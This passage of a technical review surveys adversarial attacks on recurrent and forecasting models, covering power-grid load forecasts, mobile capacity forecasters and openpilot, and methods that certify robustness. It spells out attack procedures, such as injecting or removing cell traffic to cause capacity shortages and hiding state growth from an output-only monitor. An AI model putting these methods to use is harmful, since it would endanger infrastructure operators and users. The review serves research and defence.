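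Chen and Zhang's team fed the false forecasts into a simulated system with seven generators. When the attacker lowered the forecasts, the system shed load on 19 or 22 of 70 days, depending on the attack. The operator kept a reserve of 3% of the forecast, or 285 megawatts for a forecast of 9,500, but the false temperatures could lower the forecast by more than 1,000 megawatts. The load also changed faster than the generators could follow on at least 60 of the 70 days. Chen and colleagues give no such counts for unaltered forecasts, so some of these failures may have come from the simplicity of the simulated system rather than the attacks. Raising the forecasts did less harm. On the worst days, it added four to five hours' worth of normal operating costs.

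In a follow-up paper, *Vulnerabilities of Power System Operations to Load Forecasting Data Injection Attacks*, Chen, Tan and colleagues (2019) simulated grids with 14 and 118 nodes. An attacker who also knew the grid's layout could pick the nodes where false forecasts would do the most damage.

A grid has less room for error when it restarts after a blackout. In *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration*, Chao, Ma and Zhang (2025) changed only the few weather values with the largest gradients. On a 123-node test network, these changes made some stages of the restoration plan impossible to carry out, because supply could not match the load or could not change fast enough.

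These attackers have plenty of time to compute their perturbations. Chen and colleagues' query attack on the LSTM took 0.25 seconds on a laptop, and the forecast was for the next day. Attackers may also be able to keep up with an industrial plant that reports every second. *Adversarial Attacks on Time-Series Intrusion Detection for Industrial Control Systems* (2019) and *Adversarial Attacks and Mitigation for Anomaly Detectors of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2021) both study LSTMs that detect tampering at a small water-treatment plant. In the 2021 study, computing perturbations for 449,909 records took four to six hours on a laptop, or 0.03 to 0.05 seconds per record. That is fast enough for a live attack if the calculation needs no later records.

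### One measurement in several forecasts

An attacker working in real time cannot change past inputs or see future ones. If the forecaster uses a sliding window, each measurement also appears in several successive windows, and the attacker cannot give it a different false value in each.

Attacks that treat every window separately can perturb the same measurement differently in different windows. Su, Bao and Zhang (2026), in *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting*, prevent this by adding up the gradients from all the windows that contain a measurement and choosing one perturbation for all of them. With changes of up to 10% of each value, their attack raised the squared error on electricity data by 14.8% for a recurrent forecaster and 24.2% for a convolutional one. When they made PGD consistent across windows by picking one of its conflicting perturbations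 at random, the increases were only 6.1% and 4.1%.

Their method still needs the complete recording, because it computes gradients from later windows and from the true values being forecast. Miermont, Fiandrino and Suarez-Tangil (2026), in *On the Effects of Online Black-Box Attacks against Mobile Network Capacity Forecasters*, designed an attack to satisfy all three constraints. The repository of IMDEA Networks, their institute in Madrid, dates the paper 30 June 2026 and lists no journal or conference. Miermont had presented the work at the institute that April, in a talk called *Investigating Online Attacks on Mobile Network Forecasters under Temporal Constraints*.

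### Adding traffic, removing it or doing nothing

A mobile operator who reserves too little capacity breaks its service agreements with customers, while too much capacity wastes money. The forecaster in this study therefore predicts how much capacity to reserve, which should be slightly more than the expected traffic. Its cost depends on z, the reserved capacity minus the actual traffic, on a scale where 1 is roughly the peak traffic:

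cost = 1 − 0.1·z if z ≤ 0

cost = 1 − 10·z if 0 < z ≤ 0.1

cost = z − 0.1 if z > 0.1

A margin of 0.1 carries no penalty, a margin of 0.3 carries a penalty of 0.2, and any shortage carries a penalty of at least 1. Lowering an ideal forecast by 0.1 therefore adds ten times as large a penalty as raising it by 0.1.

At each time step, the attack works as follows:

1. The attacker forecasts the next traffic value with a separate model.
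2. The attacker queries the victim model with three versions of the current value: unchanged, raised by ε, and lowered by ε.
3. The attacker computes what each of the three resulting forecasts would cost the operator if the predicted traffic arrived.
4. The attacker adds or removes traffic, whichever costs the operator more, or does nothing if neither would increase the cost.

The attacker doesn't need the victim model's parameters but must be able to query the model or a substitute for it. The attacker can measure a cell's traffic with a software-defined radio because some of the network's control messages are unencrypted. The attacker adds traffic using phones or other devices on the network, and removes it by disconnecting devices that had been sending data continuously. Removing 10% of the peak therefore requires generating that much traffic beforehand, and the recorded data do not include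 this extra traffic. The added traffic is also real demand that the network must carry, and the attacker's calculation ignores how the next change will affect that demand.

Miermont and colleagues tested the attack on data recorded every ten minutes from 25 cells in Milan, and on hourly data that the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) released for 30 cells. The target model was a convolutional network that took six values as input and forecast one step ahead. The table gives averages for ε = 0.1, or 10% of peak traffic, when the attacker has a fairly accurate forecast.

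| | Milan | ITU |
|---|---|---|
| Cost without attack | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Cost under attack | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| Steps with a shortage, without attack | 2.9% | 2.3% |
| Steps with a shortage, under attack | 10.5% | 4.4% |

Each shortage costs about 1, so the extra shortages in Milan directly account for about 0.08 of the 0.18 increase. Most of the rest must come from forecasts that ended up too close to the traffic or far above it. The attack moved the forecasts by similar amounts on both datasets, 21% in Milan and 17% on the ITU data. But more of the Milan forecasts already had only a small margin, so a similar shift caused more shortages. An operator could reduce the danger by reserving more capacity, and the cost of doing so is easy to calculate.

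### What the attacker's own forecast is for

The attack became stronger as the attacker's forecast improved. When the attacker knew the true future traffic, the cost in Milan reached about 3.1 times its normal level, compared with 2.4 times with the fairly accurate forecast. Attacks using a poor forecast did less damage, but still more than adding or removing traffic at random.

Joe and colleagues' attacker chose the target output in advance and predicted future inputs to trace how a perturbation would pass through the victim's memory. Random future inputs worked almost as well. In the mobile-network attack, the victim's next forecast depends only on values that have already arrived, so the attacker needs to predict future traffic only to judge whether a higher or a lower forecast would cost more. An attacker who only wanted to cause shortages could choose the lowest forecast every time,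 without predicting anything. Miermont and colleagues did not test this simpler attack.

They also simulated the attacker's forecasts by adding random noise to the true future traffic instead of building a forecaster. The mean squared error was 0.025 for the fairly accurate forecast and 0.10 for the poor one. If these errors are on the same scale as the traffic, even the better forecast is typically off by 16% of the peak, which is more than the perturbation. A real forecaster might well be more accurate, but its errors might also stay in the same direction for hours, whereas this noise averages out to zero.

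### Attacking one step in ten

The attacker in Milan could act at every step, whereas in *INTARG*, Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues limit the attack to about one step in ten and study which steps to choose. The target model forecasts a household's electricity use one minute ahead, and the attacker knows all the model's parameters.

For each forecast, another model outputs a prediction interval, a range that should contain the true value with a set probability. The attacker keeps a list of recent interval widths and attacks whenever the current width is in the top tenth. It computes the perturbation with FGSM or one of two iterative versions of it.

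The attack chooses steps with wide prediction intervals, where the forecaster is least certain, although *INTARG* describes them as the steps where the model is most confident. The paper explains that the intervals widen when demand is volatile and narrow when it is stable. The chosen steps often fall at peak demand, so attacking them could still make sense, because errors at the peak may cost the operator most.

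The main result is a forecasting error up to 2.42 times the baseline on data from 25 houses in Texas, and up to 2.17 times on another household dataset. The baseline is the error under a similar attack that ignores the interval widths, not the error without an attack. Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues measure the error only on the attacked steps and do not report the error on those steps without the attack. A forecaster makes larger errors when demand is volatile, so choosing volatile steps would produce a ratio above 1 even if the perturbations had no effect.

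Their results for different budgets suggest that this explains much of the gap. The table gives the root-mean-square error under FGSM on the Texas data.

| ε | Steps with wide intervals | Baseline | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.230 | 0.098 | 2.3 |
| 0.10 | 0.245 | 0.130 | 1.9 |
| 0.15 | 0.257 | 0.161 | 1.6 |

Tripling the budget adds 0.027 to the error on the chosen steps and 0.063 to the baseline's error. Extrapolating both trends linearly to a budget of zero gives errors of roughly 0.22 and 0.07, although the true relationship may not be linear. Measuring the error on the same steps without perturbations would show the actual values.

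The attack also needs the next measurement, or a substitute, to calculate the loss, and the paper does not explain how a live attacker would get either. Mladenovic and colleagues' method for choosing when to attack directly estimates the harm from each alteration. This is a better guide than the width of an interval, which shows where the forecaster is uncertain but not how much a perturbation would change the forecast.

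### How long a false value lasts

The attacked models in both studies are convolutional networks with a sliding input window. In the Milan experiment, a false value could affect six forecasts before it left the window. After the attack stopped, its effect was strongest on the next forecast, still noticeable on the one after, and then faded as the remaining false values left the window.

A recurrent model that runs continuously has no such cut-off. In the recurrence h(t+1) = 0.9·h(t) + x(t), where 0.9 is the retention factor, 53% of a false value's effect remains after six steps (0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53). The table compares this with other retention factors and with a model that weights the last six inputs equally.

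| Steps since the false value first took effect | Six-step window | Factor 0.5 | Factor 0.9 | Factor 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 13% | 73% | 97% |
| 6 | 0% | 2% | 53% | 94% |
| 12 | 0% | less than 0.1% | 28% | 89% |
| 24 | 0% | less than 0.1% | 8% | 79% |

Persistence matters most to an attacker who acts rarely. Suppose the attacker raises one value in ten, at regular intervals. With the six-step window, four of every ten forecasts use no false value. With a factor of 0.9, every forecast is shifted, by between 0.59 and 1.54 times the effect of a single false value. *INTARG*'s measure of error would miss most of this damage because it leaves out the steps between attacks.

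A fixed window also limits how many inputs a proof of robustness has to cover, but the window can be long. *LSTM-based Load Forecasting Robustness Against Noise Injection Attack in Microgrid* (2023) describes an LSTM that uses 1,152 measurements from the last four days to forecast the next five hours. It receives 60 new measurements every five hours, so a false batch stays in its input for 19 forecasts, and part of it stays for a twentieth. At the same five-minute spacing, the 0.9 recurrence would lose 99% of a false measurement's effect in less than four hours. Chen and colleagues' recurrent forecasters also use a fixed stretch of history. How long an attack's effect lasts therefore depends on how the operator runs the model as well as on the model's design.

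A false value can also affect forecasts in other ways after it leaves the window. Chen and colleagues mention that a forecaster can use its own outputs as inputs to predict further ahead, which carries an error forward until real measurements replace those outputs. Retraining on attacked data can make the effect last even longer. Miermont and colleagues trained new models on data attacked with ε = 0.1 and tested them on clean data. The cost rose by 0.06 after training on data from the attack with a fairly accurate forecast, and by 0.10 after training on randomly changed data. An attacker who wants to damage future models may therefore do better with random changes than with carefully chosen ones.

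In a model with a hidden state, an attack can also build up before it affects the output. In *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting*, Anand and Pappas (2026) studied a forecaster of hourly electricity use built from linear recurrences. They derived error bounds that grow with the size of the state and with instability in the recurrence. They also noted that in some such models an attacker can make the state grow while the output hardly changes.

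If the recurrence above has output y(t) = 2·h(t) + x(t), an attacker can make a small shift in its state grow without changing the output. Once a small push has shifted the state by e, the attacker adds −2e to the input. The two changes cancel in the output, but the state's shift becomes 0.9e − 2e = −1.1e, which is 10% larger than before. Repeating this for 50 steps turns a shift of 0.01 into one of about 1.2, and when the attacker stops, the output is wrong by about 2.3. The changes to the input grow to a similar size, so a limit on each input value would stop the attack much earlier. A monitor that checked only the output would detect nothing until the attack was over.

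## Proving bounds on what an attacker can do to a recurrent model

A model that survives one attack may still fail against a better one. Kumar, Sadasivan and Feizi (2023), in *Provable Robustness for Streaming Models with a Sliding Window*, point out that stronger attacks have broken many defences that did well in earlier tests. Similarly, an LSTM seemed to protect the simulated HalfCheetah robot until researchers trained an attacker against it.

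A certificate is a mathematical proof that no perturbation within a stated budget can change the output by more than a stated amount. It holds for attacks nobody has thought of yet and for attackers who know every parameter and future input. It does not apply outside the budget, so a proof about small changes to every pixel does not cover a printed patch.

Calculating the exact worst case is rarely feasible. Shao, Fesser and Kwiatkowska (2024), in *STR-Cert*, note that the exact problem is NP-complete even for a simple feedforward network, so no known method solves every large case quickly. Researchers therefore calculate a range that is guaranteed to contain every possible output but may be wider than necessary. If every output in the range is acceptable, the proof is complete. Otherwise, the model may be vulnerable, or the range may be too wide.

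### How bounds pass through an LSTM

The calculation starts with a range for each input value, from ε below the true value to ε above it, and works through the network one operation at a time. Weighted sums are easy to handle, but an LSTM's gates are harder because each gate multiplies one uncertain quantity by another.

Suppose a gate's input x lies between −0.2 and 0.2, and the candidate's input y lies between 0.4 and 0.6. The gate applies the sigmoid function σ, which gives a value between 0.450 and 0.550. The candidate applies tanh, which gives a value between 0.380 and 0.537. The product of the two values therefore lies between 0.450 × 0.380 ≈ 0.17 and 0.550 × 0.537 ≈ 0.30.

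This range is exact if x and y vary independently. In an LSTM they don't, because both depend on the same input and the same hidden state. If y equals 0.5 − 0.5x, for example, a large gate value always comes with a small candidate value, and the product stays between 0.209 and 0.242, so the calculated range is almost four times as wide as the true one.

Sloping planes can preserve this relationship. For all x and y in the two ranges,

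0.12·x + 0.39·y + 0.028 ≤ σ(x)·tanh(y) ≤ 0.12·x + 0.39·y + 0.040

Substituting y = 0.5 − 0.5x gives a range of 0.208 to 0.250, which is close to the true range. Such bounds are called polyhedral because the planes enclose a solid with flat faces.

The planes that bound each nonlinear function leave some slack between the calculated range and the true one, and in a recurrent network this slack carries into the next step. If each step adds 0.01 of slack and passes on 90% of what it received, the total never exceeds 0.1. But wider ranges force the planes further apart, so the slack can grow even if the network is stable. If each step multiplied the earlier slack by 1.1, the total would be 0.57 after 20 steps and 7.2 after 45. An LSTM's outputs always lie between −1 and 1, so a bound with 7.2 of slack would be useless.

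### PROVER

Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tighter Truncated Rectangular Prism Approximation for RNN Robustness Verification*, trace this approach to POPQORN (Ko and colleagues, 2019), the first method to carry linear bounds through a recurrent network. POPQORN could handle only small networks, and its bounds were often loose. In 2021, Du and colleagues' Cert-RNN obtained tighter bounds by treating different cases of the product separately.

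Ryou, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks*, introduced a faster method called PROVER. It finds a lower plane for each product as follows, and an upper plane in the same way:

1. It calculates the ranges of x and y and picks 100 random points within them.
2. It solves a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem, to find the plane that lies below the product at all 100 points and as close to it as possible.
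3. The product may still dip below the plane between the points. PROVER calculates the deepest dip exactly and lowers the plane by that amount.

PROVER then works backwards from the output, replacing each intermediate value with its planes until only the original inputs remain. This preserves relationships between values that separate ranges would lose.

The plane that fits one product best does not always give the tightest bound on the final output. PROVER therefore divides the rectangle of possible x and y values into triangles, fits an additional plane to each one, and takes a weighted average of all the planes. It adjusts the weights by gradient descent to tighten the final bound. Any weighted average of valid bounds is also valid, so the only risk of choosing poor weights is that the proof fails.

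Ryou and colleagues illustrate this with a single LSTM cell that chooses between two classes. Certifying it requires showing that the correct class always scores higher than the other. With one plane per bound, they could prove only that the correct class's score minus the other's was at least −0.11. The weighted planes raised this lower bound to 0.01, which completes the proof.

### What PROVER could certify

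Ryou and colleagues cut images of handwritten digits into four or seven slices and fed them to an LSTM one slice at a time. The attacker could change every pixel by 0.01, or about 2.5 brightness steps in 255. The table gives the share of 100 correctly classified images for which PROVER proved that no such change could alter the answer.

| Slices | LSTM layers | Units per layer | One plane | Weighted planes | Time, weighted planes (s) |
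|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 32 | 89% | 91% | 14.5 |
| 4 | 2 | 32 | 73% | 92% | 29.1 |
| 4 | 3 | 32 | 65% | 95% | 43.1 |
| 4 | 1 | 128 | 95% | 95% | 52.4 |
| 7 | 1 | 32 | 56% | 63% | 32.1 |

Adding units slowed the calculation but did not reduce the certified share. Adding three more slices reduced that share by 28 percentage points. In a separate test, Ryou and colleagues let the attacker change only one slice, and the provable budget was smallest for the early slices, whose slack passes through the most steps. For the first slice, PROVER took 65 seconds per image with one plane and 348 seconds with weighted planes, compared with 2,160 seconds for POPQORN.

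The speech experiments used longer sequences. One LSTM classified spoken digits from 15 frames of sound on average, and another distinguished 35 spoken words. Ryou and colleagues also derived bounds for the calculations that turn sound into the LSTM's input. Replacing these bounds with simple ranges reduced the share of digits certified with one plane from 70% to 20% at a budget of −80 decibels.

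The decibel figures compare the peak of the perturbation with the peak of the speech. On the 35 words, PROVER certified 75% of recordings at −110 decibels and 46% at −100. Ordinary 16-bit audio rounds each sample to a whole number of steps, and one step is about −90 decibels in a recording at full volume. At −100 decibels, an attacker can therefore change a sample by only about a third of a step. The audible bursts of noise in Gong and colleagues' live attack were tens of thousands of times larger.

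The largest certified network had four LSTM layers of 256 units each and used a phone's motion sensors to recognise activities such as walking. Each input covered at most six seconds of sensor data, split into half-second windows.

### Tighter bounds since 2020

PROVER fits the lower and upper planes separately. Lin and colleagues' method, DeepPrism, chooses them together to enclose as small a solid as possible. On digits in seven slices with a perturbation budget of 0.012, DeepPrism certified 53% and PROVER 14% when both used one plane per bound. On the 35 spoken words at −100 decibels, DeepPrism certified only slightly more than PROVER, 46% compared with 44%. With weighted planes, the two methods gave similar results on digits.

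Lin and colleagues certified more digits by dividing the rectangle more finely. On a two-layer LSTM with a perturbation budget of 0.02, they certified 20% with PROVER's four triangles and 64% with sixteen smaller rectangles, while the running time rose from 22 to 38 seconds.

In *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement*, Lin and Hong (2026) split the problem into cases. Many networks use units called ReLUs, which output zero for a negative input and pass a positive input through unchanged. A straight line fits a ReLU's output badly if its input could have either sign, so Lin and Hong consider the negative and positive cases separately. Within each case, the unit is exactly linear. In their example, the correct class scored at least 0.18 and its rival at most 0.21, so the proof failed. After they split one unit, the correct class scored at least 0.23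 and its rival at most 0.19 in one case, and at least 0.27 and at most 0.17 in the other, which proves the input safe.

Every split can double the number of cases, so Lin and Hong split only the units with the most influence on the output. They raised the budget in steps of 0.001 until the ordinary bounds failed, then checked whether splitting could complete the proof at that budget. For simple recurrent networks with 16 tanh units reading pen strokes, splitting succeeded for 30 of 50 inputs at 30 time steps and 16 of 50 at 45. With 128 units, it succeeded for 3 of 50 at 30 steps and 1 of 50 at 45. The largest LSTM in the study had 32 units and 7 steps, and splitting succeeded for 8 of 50 inputs.

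Each of these proofs covers only one recorded input. Using them while driving would require a new proof for each new sequence of images, and PROVER took half a minute to process seven slices of a digit.

### A guarantee for a whole stream

Kumar and colleagues certify a model's average performance over a stream of any length. The model must use a sliding window of w inputs, and it adds random noise to each input before using it. The attacker sits between the data source and the model, knows all the parameters, and can give the same measurement a different false value in each window. The budget ε limits only the average size of the changes, so the attacker can make larger changes at critical moments.

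The proof relies on the noise making the original and altered inputs hard to tell apart. If s is the standard deviation of the noise, a change of size ε alters the probability of any outcome by at most

ψ(ε) = erf(ε / (2√2·s))

where erf is the error function from statistics. Each input appears in at most w windows, so it can do this much damage at most w times, and the average performance falls by at most w·ψ(ε).

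If ε is a tenth of s, ψ is about 0.04, so a model with a window of 2 can lose at most 8 percentage points of accuracy. For a window of 10, which openpilot's current model would have with 2 seconds of history at 5 images a second, the limit is 40 points. For a window of 26, the limit exceeds 100 points, so it no longer guarantees any accuracy.

The proof does not cover recurrent networks because one input can affect every later output, so the number of outputs it can corrupt grows with the length of the stream. Replacing the network with a model that reads a long window of recent inputs does not help much. For a recurrence with factor 0.9, Miller and Hardt's formula gives a window of 66 steps, and the guarantee would then be nontrivial only if ε were below about 4% of s.

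Kumar and colleagues tested the method with windows of 2 on speech commands and motion-sensor data, using convolutional networks. It is fast enough for control because it needs only one noisy copy of each input, while the usual methods based on noise run the model about a million times per input. Camera images are a problem, however. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the values, so changing every pixel of a 64-by-64 greyscale image by 0.05 gives a size of 3.2. With s = 0.8, the largest noise in the speech tests, ψ would be 0.95, and the method would guarantee nothing for any window longer than one.

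A guarantee about the average is also weak for a car, because the attacker can choose when the errors occur. Suppose the average budget is 0.032, enough to make that change to one image in a hundred. The same noise and a window of 2 then limit the loss to 3.2 points, which still allows 19 seconds of wrong outputs in ten minutes of driving. The attack on openpilot took less than a second to move a car out of its lane.

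### Recurrent networks built to forget

Kumar and colleagues' bound gives old and new inputs equal weight. In a network that gradually forgets, the effect of each input shrinks over time, so the total effect can be finite even if the memory never ends. In the scalar recurrence h(t+1) = a·h(t) + x(t), with a between 0 and 1, adding ε to every input shifts the state toward ε/(1 − a), and no attack that changes each input by at most ε can shift it further. This limit holds for input sequences of any length, so it doesn't need a new proof for each recording.

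Two properties extend this idea to larger networks. A system is contracting if the effect of its starting state decays exponentially, as in Miller and Hardt's stable models. It has a Lipschitz bound γ if the change in its outputs is at most γ times the change in its inputs, where each change is measured as the square root of its sum of squares over time. For the scalar recurrence, γ is 1/(1 − a). A contracting network can therefore still be fragile. When a = 0.99, the effect of each perturbation eventually fades, but an attacker can still build up a shift of 100 times ε.

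*Recurrent Equilibrium Networks* is the title of the 2021 paper that introduced a design with these properties built in. *Contraction-Based Methods for Stable Identification and Robust Machine Learning* (2021) gives its equations:

h(t+1) = A·h(t) + B₁·w(t) + B₂·x(t)

w(t) = φ(C₁·h(t) + D₁₁·w(t) + D₁₂·x(t))

Here φ is a squashing or ReLU function, and the capital letters are matrices. The output is a separate weighted sum of h, w and x. Because w(t) appears on both sides of the equation, the network has to solve for it, and the solution is the "equilibrium" in the name.

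Training could easily produce matrices that break the contraction condition. The design avoids this by computing the matrices from parameters that can take any value. In the scalar case, one could train such a parameter θ and set a = 0.9·σ(θ), which keeps a below 0.9. Ordinary gradient descent then works without checks or corrections. This construction rules out any network that exceeds the chosen bound, whereas the smoothness penalty used for LSTM policies only discourages large reactions.

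### Control experiments with bounded memory

Barbara, Wang and Manchester (2023), in *Learning Over Contracting and Lipschitz Closed-Loops for Partially-Observed Nonlinear Systems (Extended Version)*, tested these networks on two simulated control tasks. In one, an electromagnet holds a steel ball at a height of 5 centimetres. In the other, a motor swings an arm to bring a pendulum upright and balance it. Some quantities that describe each system are not measured, so the controller needs memory to estimate them.

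Each system already had a conventional controller with an observer that predicted the next measurement. The recurrent equilibrium network received the difference between the predicted and actual measurements and added a correction to the control signal. For comparison, an LSTM of similar size added a correction based directly on the measurements. Without an attack, the equilibrium network did better on the ball and the LSTM did slightly better on the pendulum.

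The attacker altered the measurements, using gradient descent over a moving horizon of 10 time steps. Barbara and colleagues recorded how large an attack had to be to move the ball by 1 centimetre or the pendulum by 30° on average. On the pendulum, the LSTM and the conventional controller were both very sensitive to attack. Equilibrium networks with a smaller γ generally withstood larger attacks but performed worse when there was no attack. But the pendulum controller with the tightest bound, γ = 25, was less robust than some with looser bounds.

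A tighter bound on the network can make the whole system less robust because the bound covers only one part of the loop. Barbara and colleagues prove that the complete loop is contracting and has a Lipschitz bound with respect to known signals, such as a target the controller should follow. The proof requires the observer's error to fade to zero, and false measurements prevent that. In their counterexample, a constant unknown disturbance makes the loop settle at different values depending on where it started. The states stay bounded, but the bound may be too large to be useful. Resistance to false measurements has therefore been shown in experiments but not proved.

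*On Robust Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz-Bounded Policy Networks* (2024) reports that policies with small Lipschitz bounds withstood noise and targeted attacks significantly better. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification for Recurrent Neural Networks via Convex Relaxation* (2025) uses Lipschitz bounds to certify the robustness of recurrent networks.

### Proofs for a closed loop

A proof about a closed loop has to cover the controlled system as well as the network. The usual approach calculates the reachable set, which contains every state the system could reach within a given number of steps. If the set doesn't overlap an unsafe region, the system is safe for that long. *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* (2025) does this for policies that see only the current state, by calculating a box around all possible next states and repeating the calculation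 from that box. With a recurrent controller, the hidden state also varies, so the calculation has to track which hidden states can occur with which system states.

Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks*, track these combinations exactly for ReLU networks. Each ReLU whose input could have either sign adds a yes-or-no variable to the description of the set. To save time, they can treat only the most important of these units exactly and enclose the rest in triangles, which makes the set larger but keeps the proof valid. They can also work backwards from an unsafe region to find the starting states that lead there.

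Zhang and Xu's main example has two carts connected by springs and dampers. One recurrent network with 8 memory units controls the carts, and another with 4 units models their motion. For a range of starting positions and speeds, Zhang and Xu calculated the exact reachable sets up to the fifth time step, with 0.1 seconds between steps. By then, nine ReLUs could have either positive or negative inputs.

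The proof covers uncertainty about where the carts start, but not interference with the measurements afterwards. A sensor attacker would add uncertainty at every step, so the sets would grow faster. The result applies to the network that imitates the carts, so a proof about real carts would also need a bound on the imitation error.

The openpilot version that Sato and colleagues attacked had 512 numbers in its hidden state, 64 times as many as this controller. Its input was images of 512 by 256 pixels, while this controller receives four numbers. The car took about 18 images to leave its lane, compared with five time steps here.

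Open-loop proofs come closer in the size of the recurrent layer. PROVER's largest network has more memory units than that openpilot model, and the 32-unit LSTM in Joe and colleagues' steering model is no larger than several certified ones. But the steering model processed 20 images of 4,096 pixels each, with a budget of 0.05, while the proofs for digits covered seven slices of 112 pixels each, with a budget of 0.01. A proof for the steering model would also have to cover the convolutional layers before the LSTM. Shao and colleagues have extended polyhedral bounds to models with this structure that read text in photographs.
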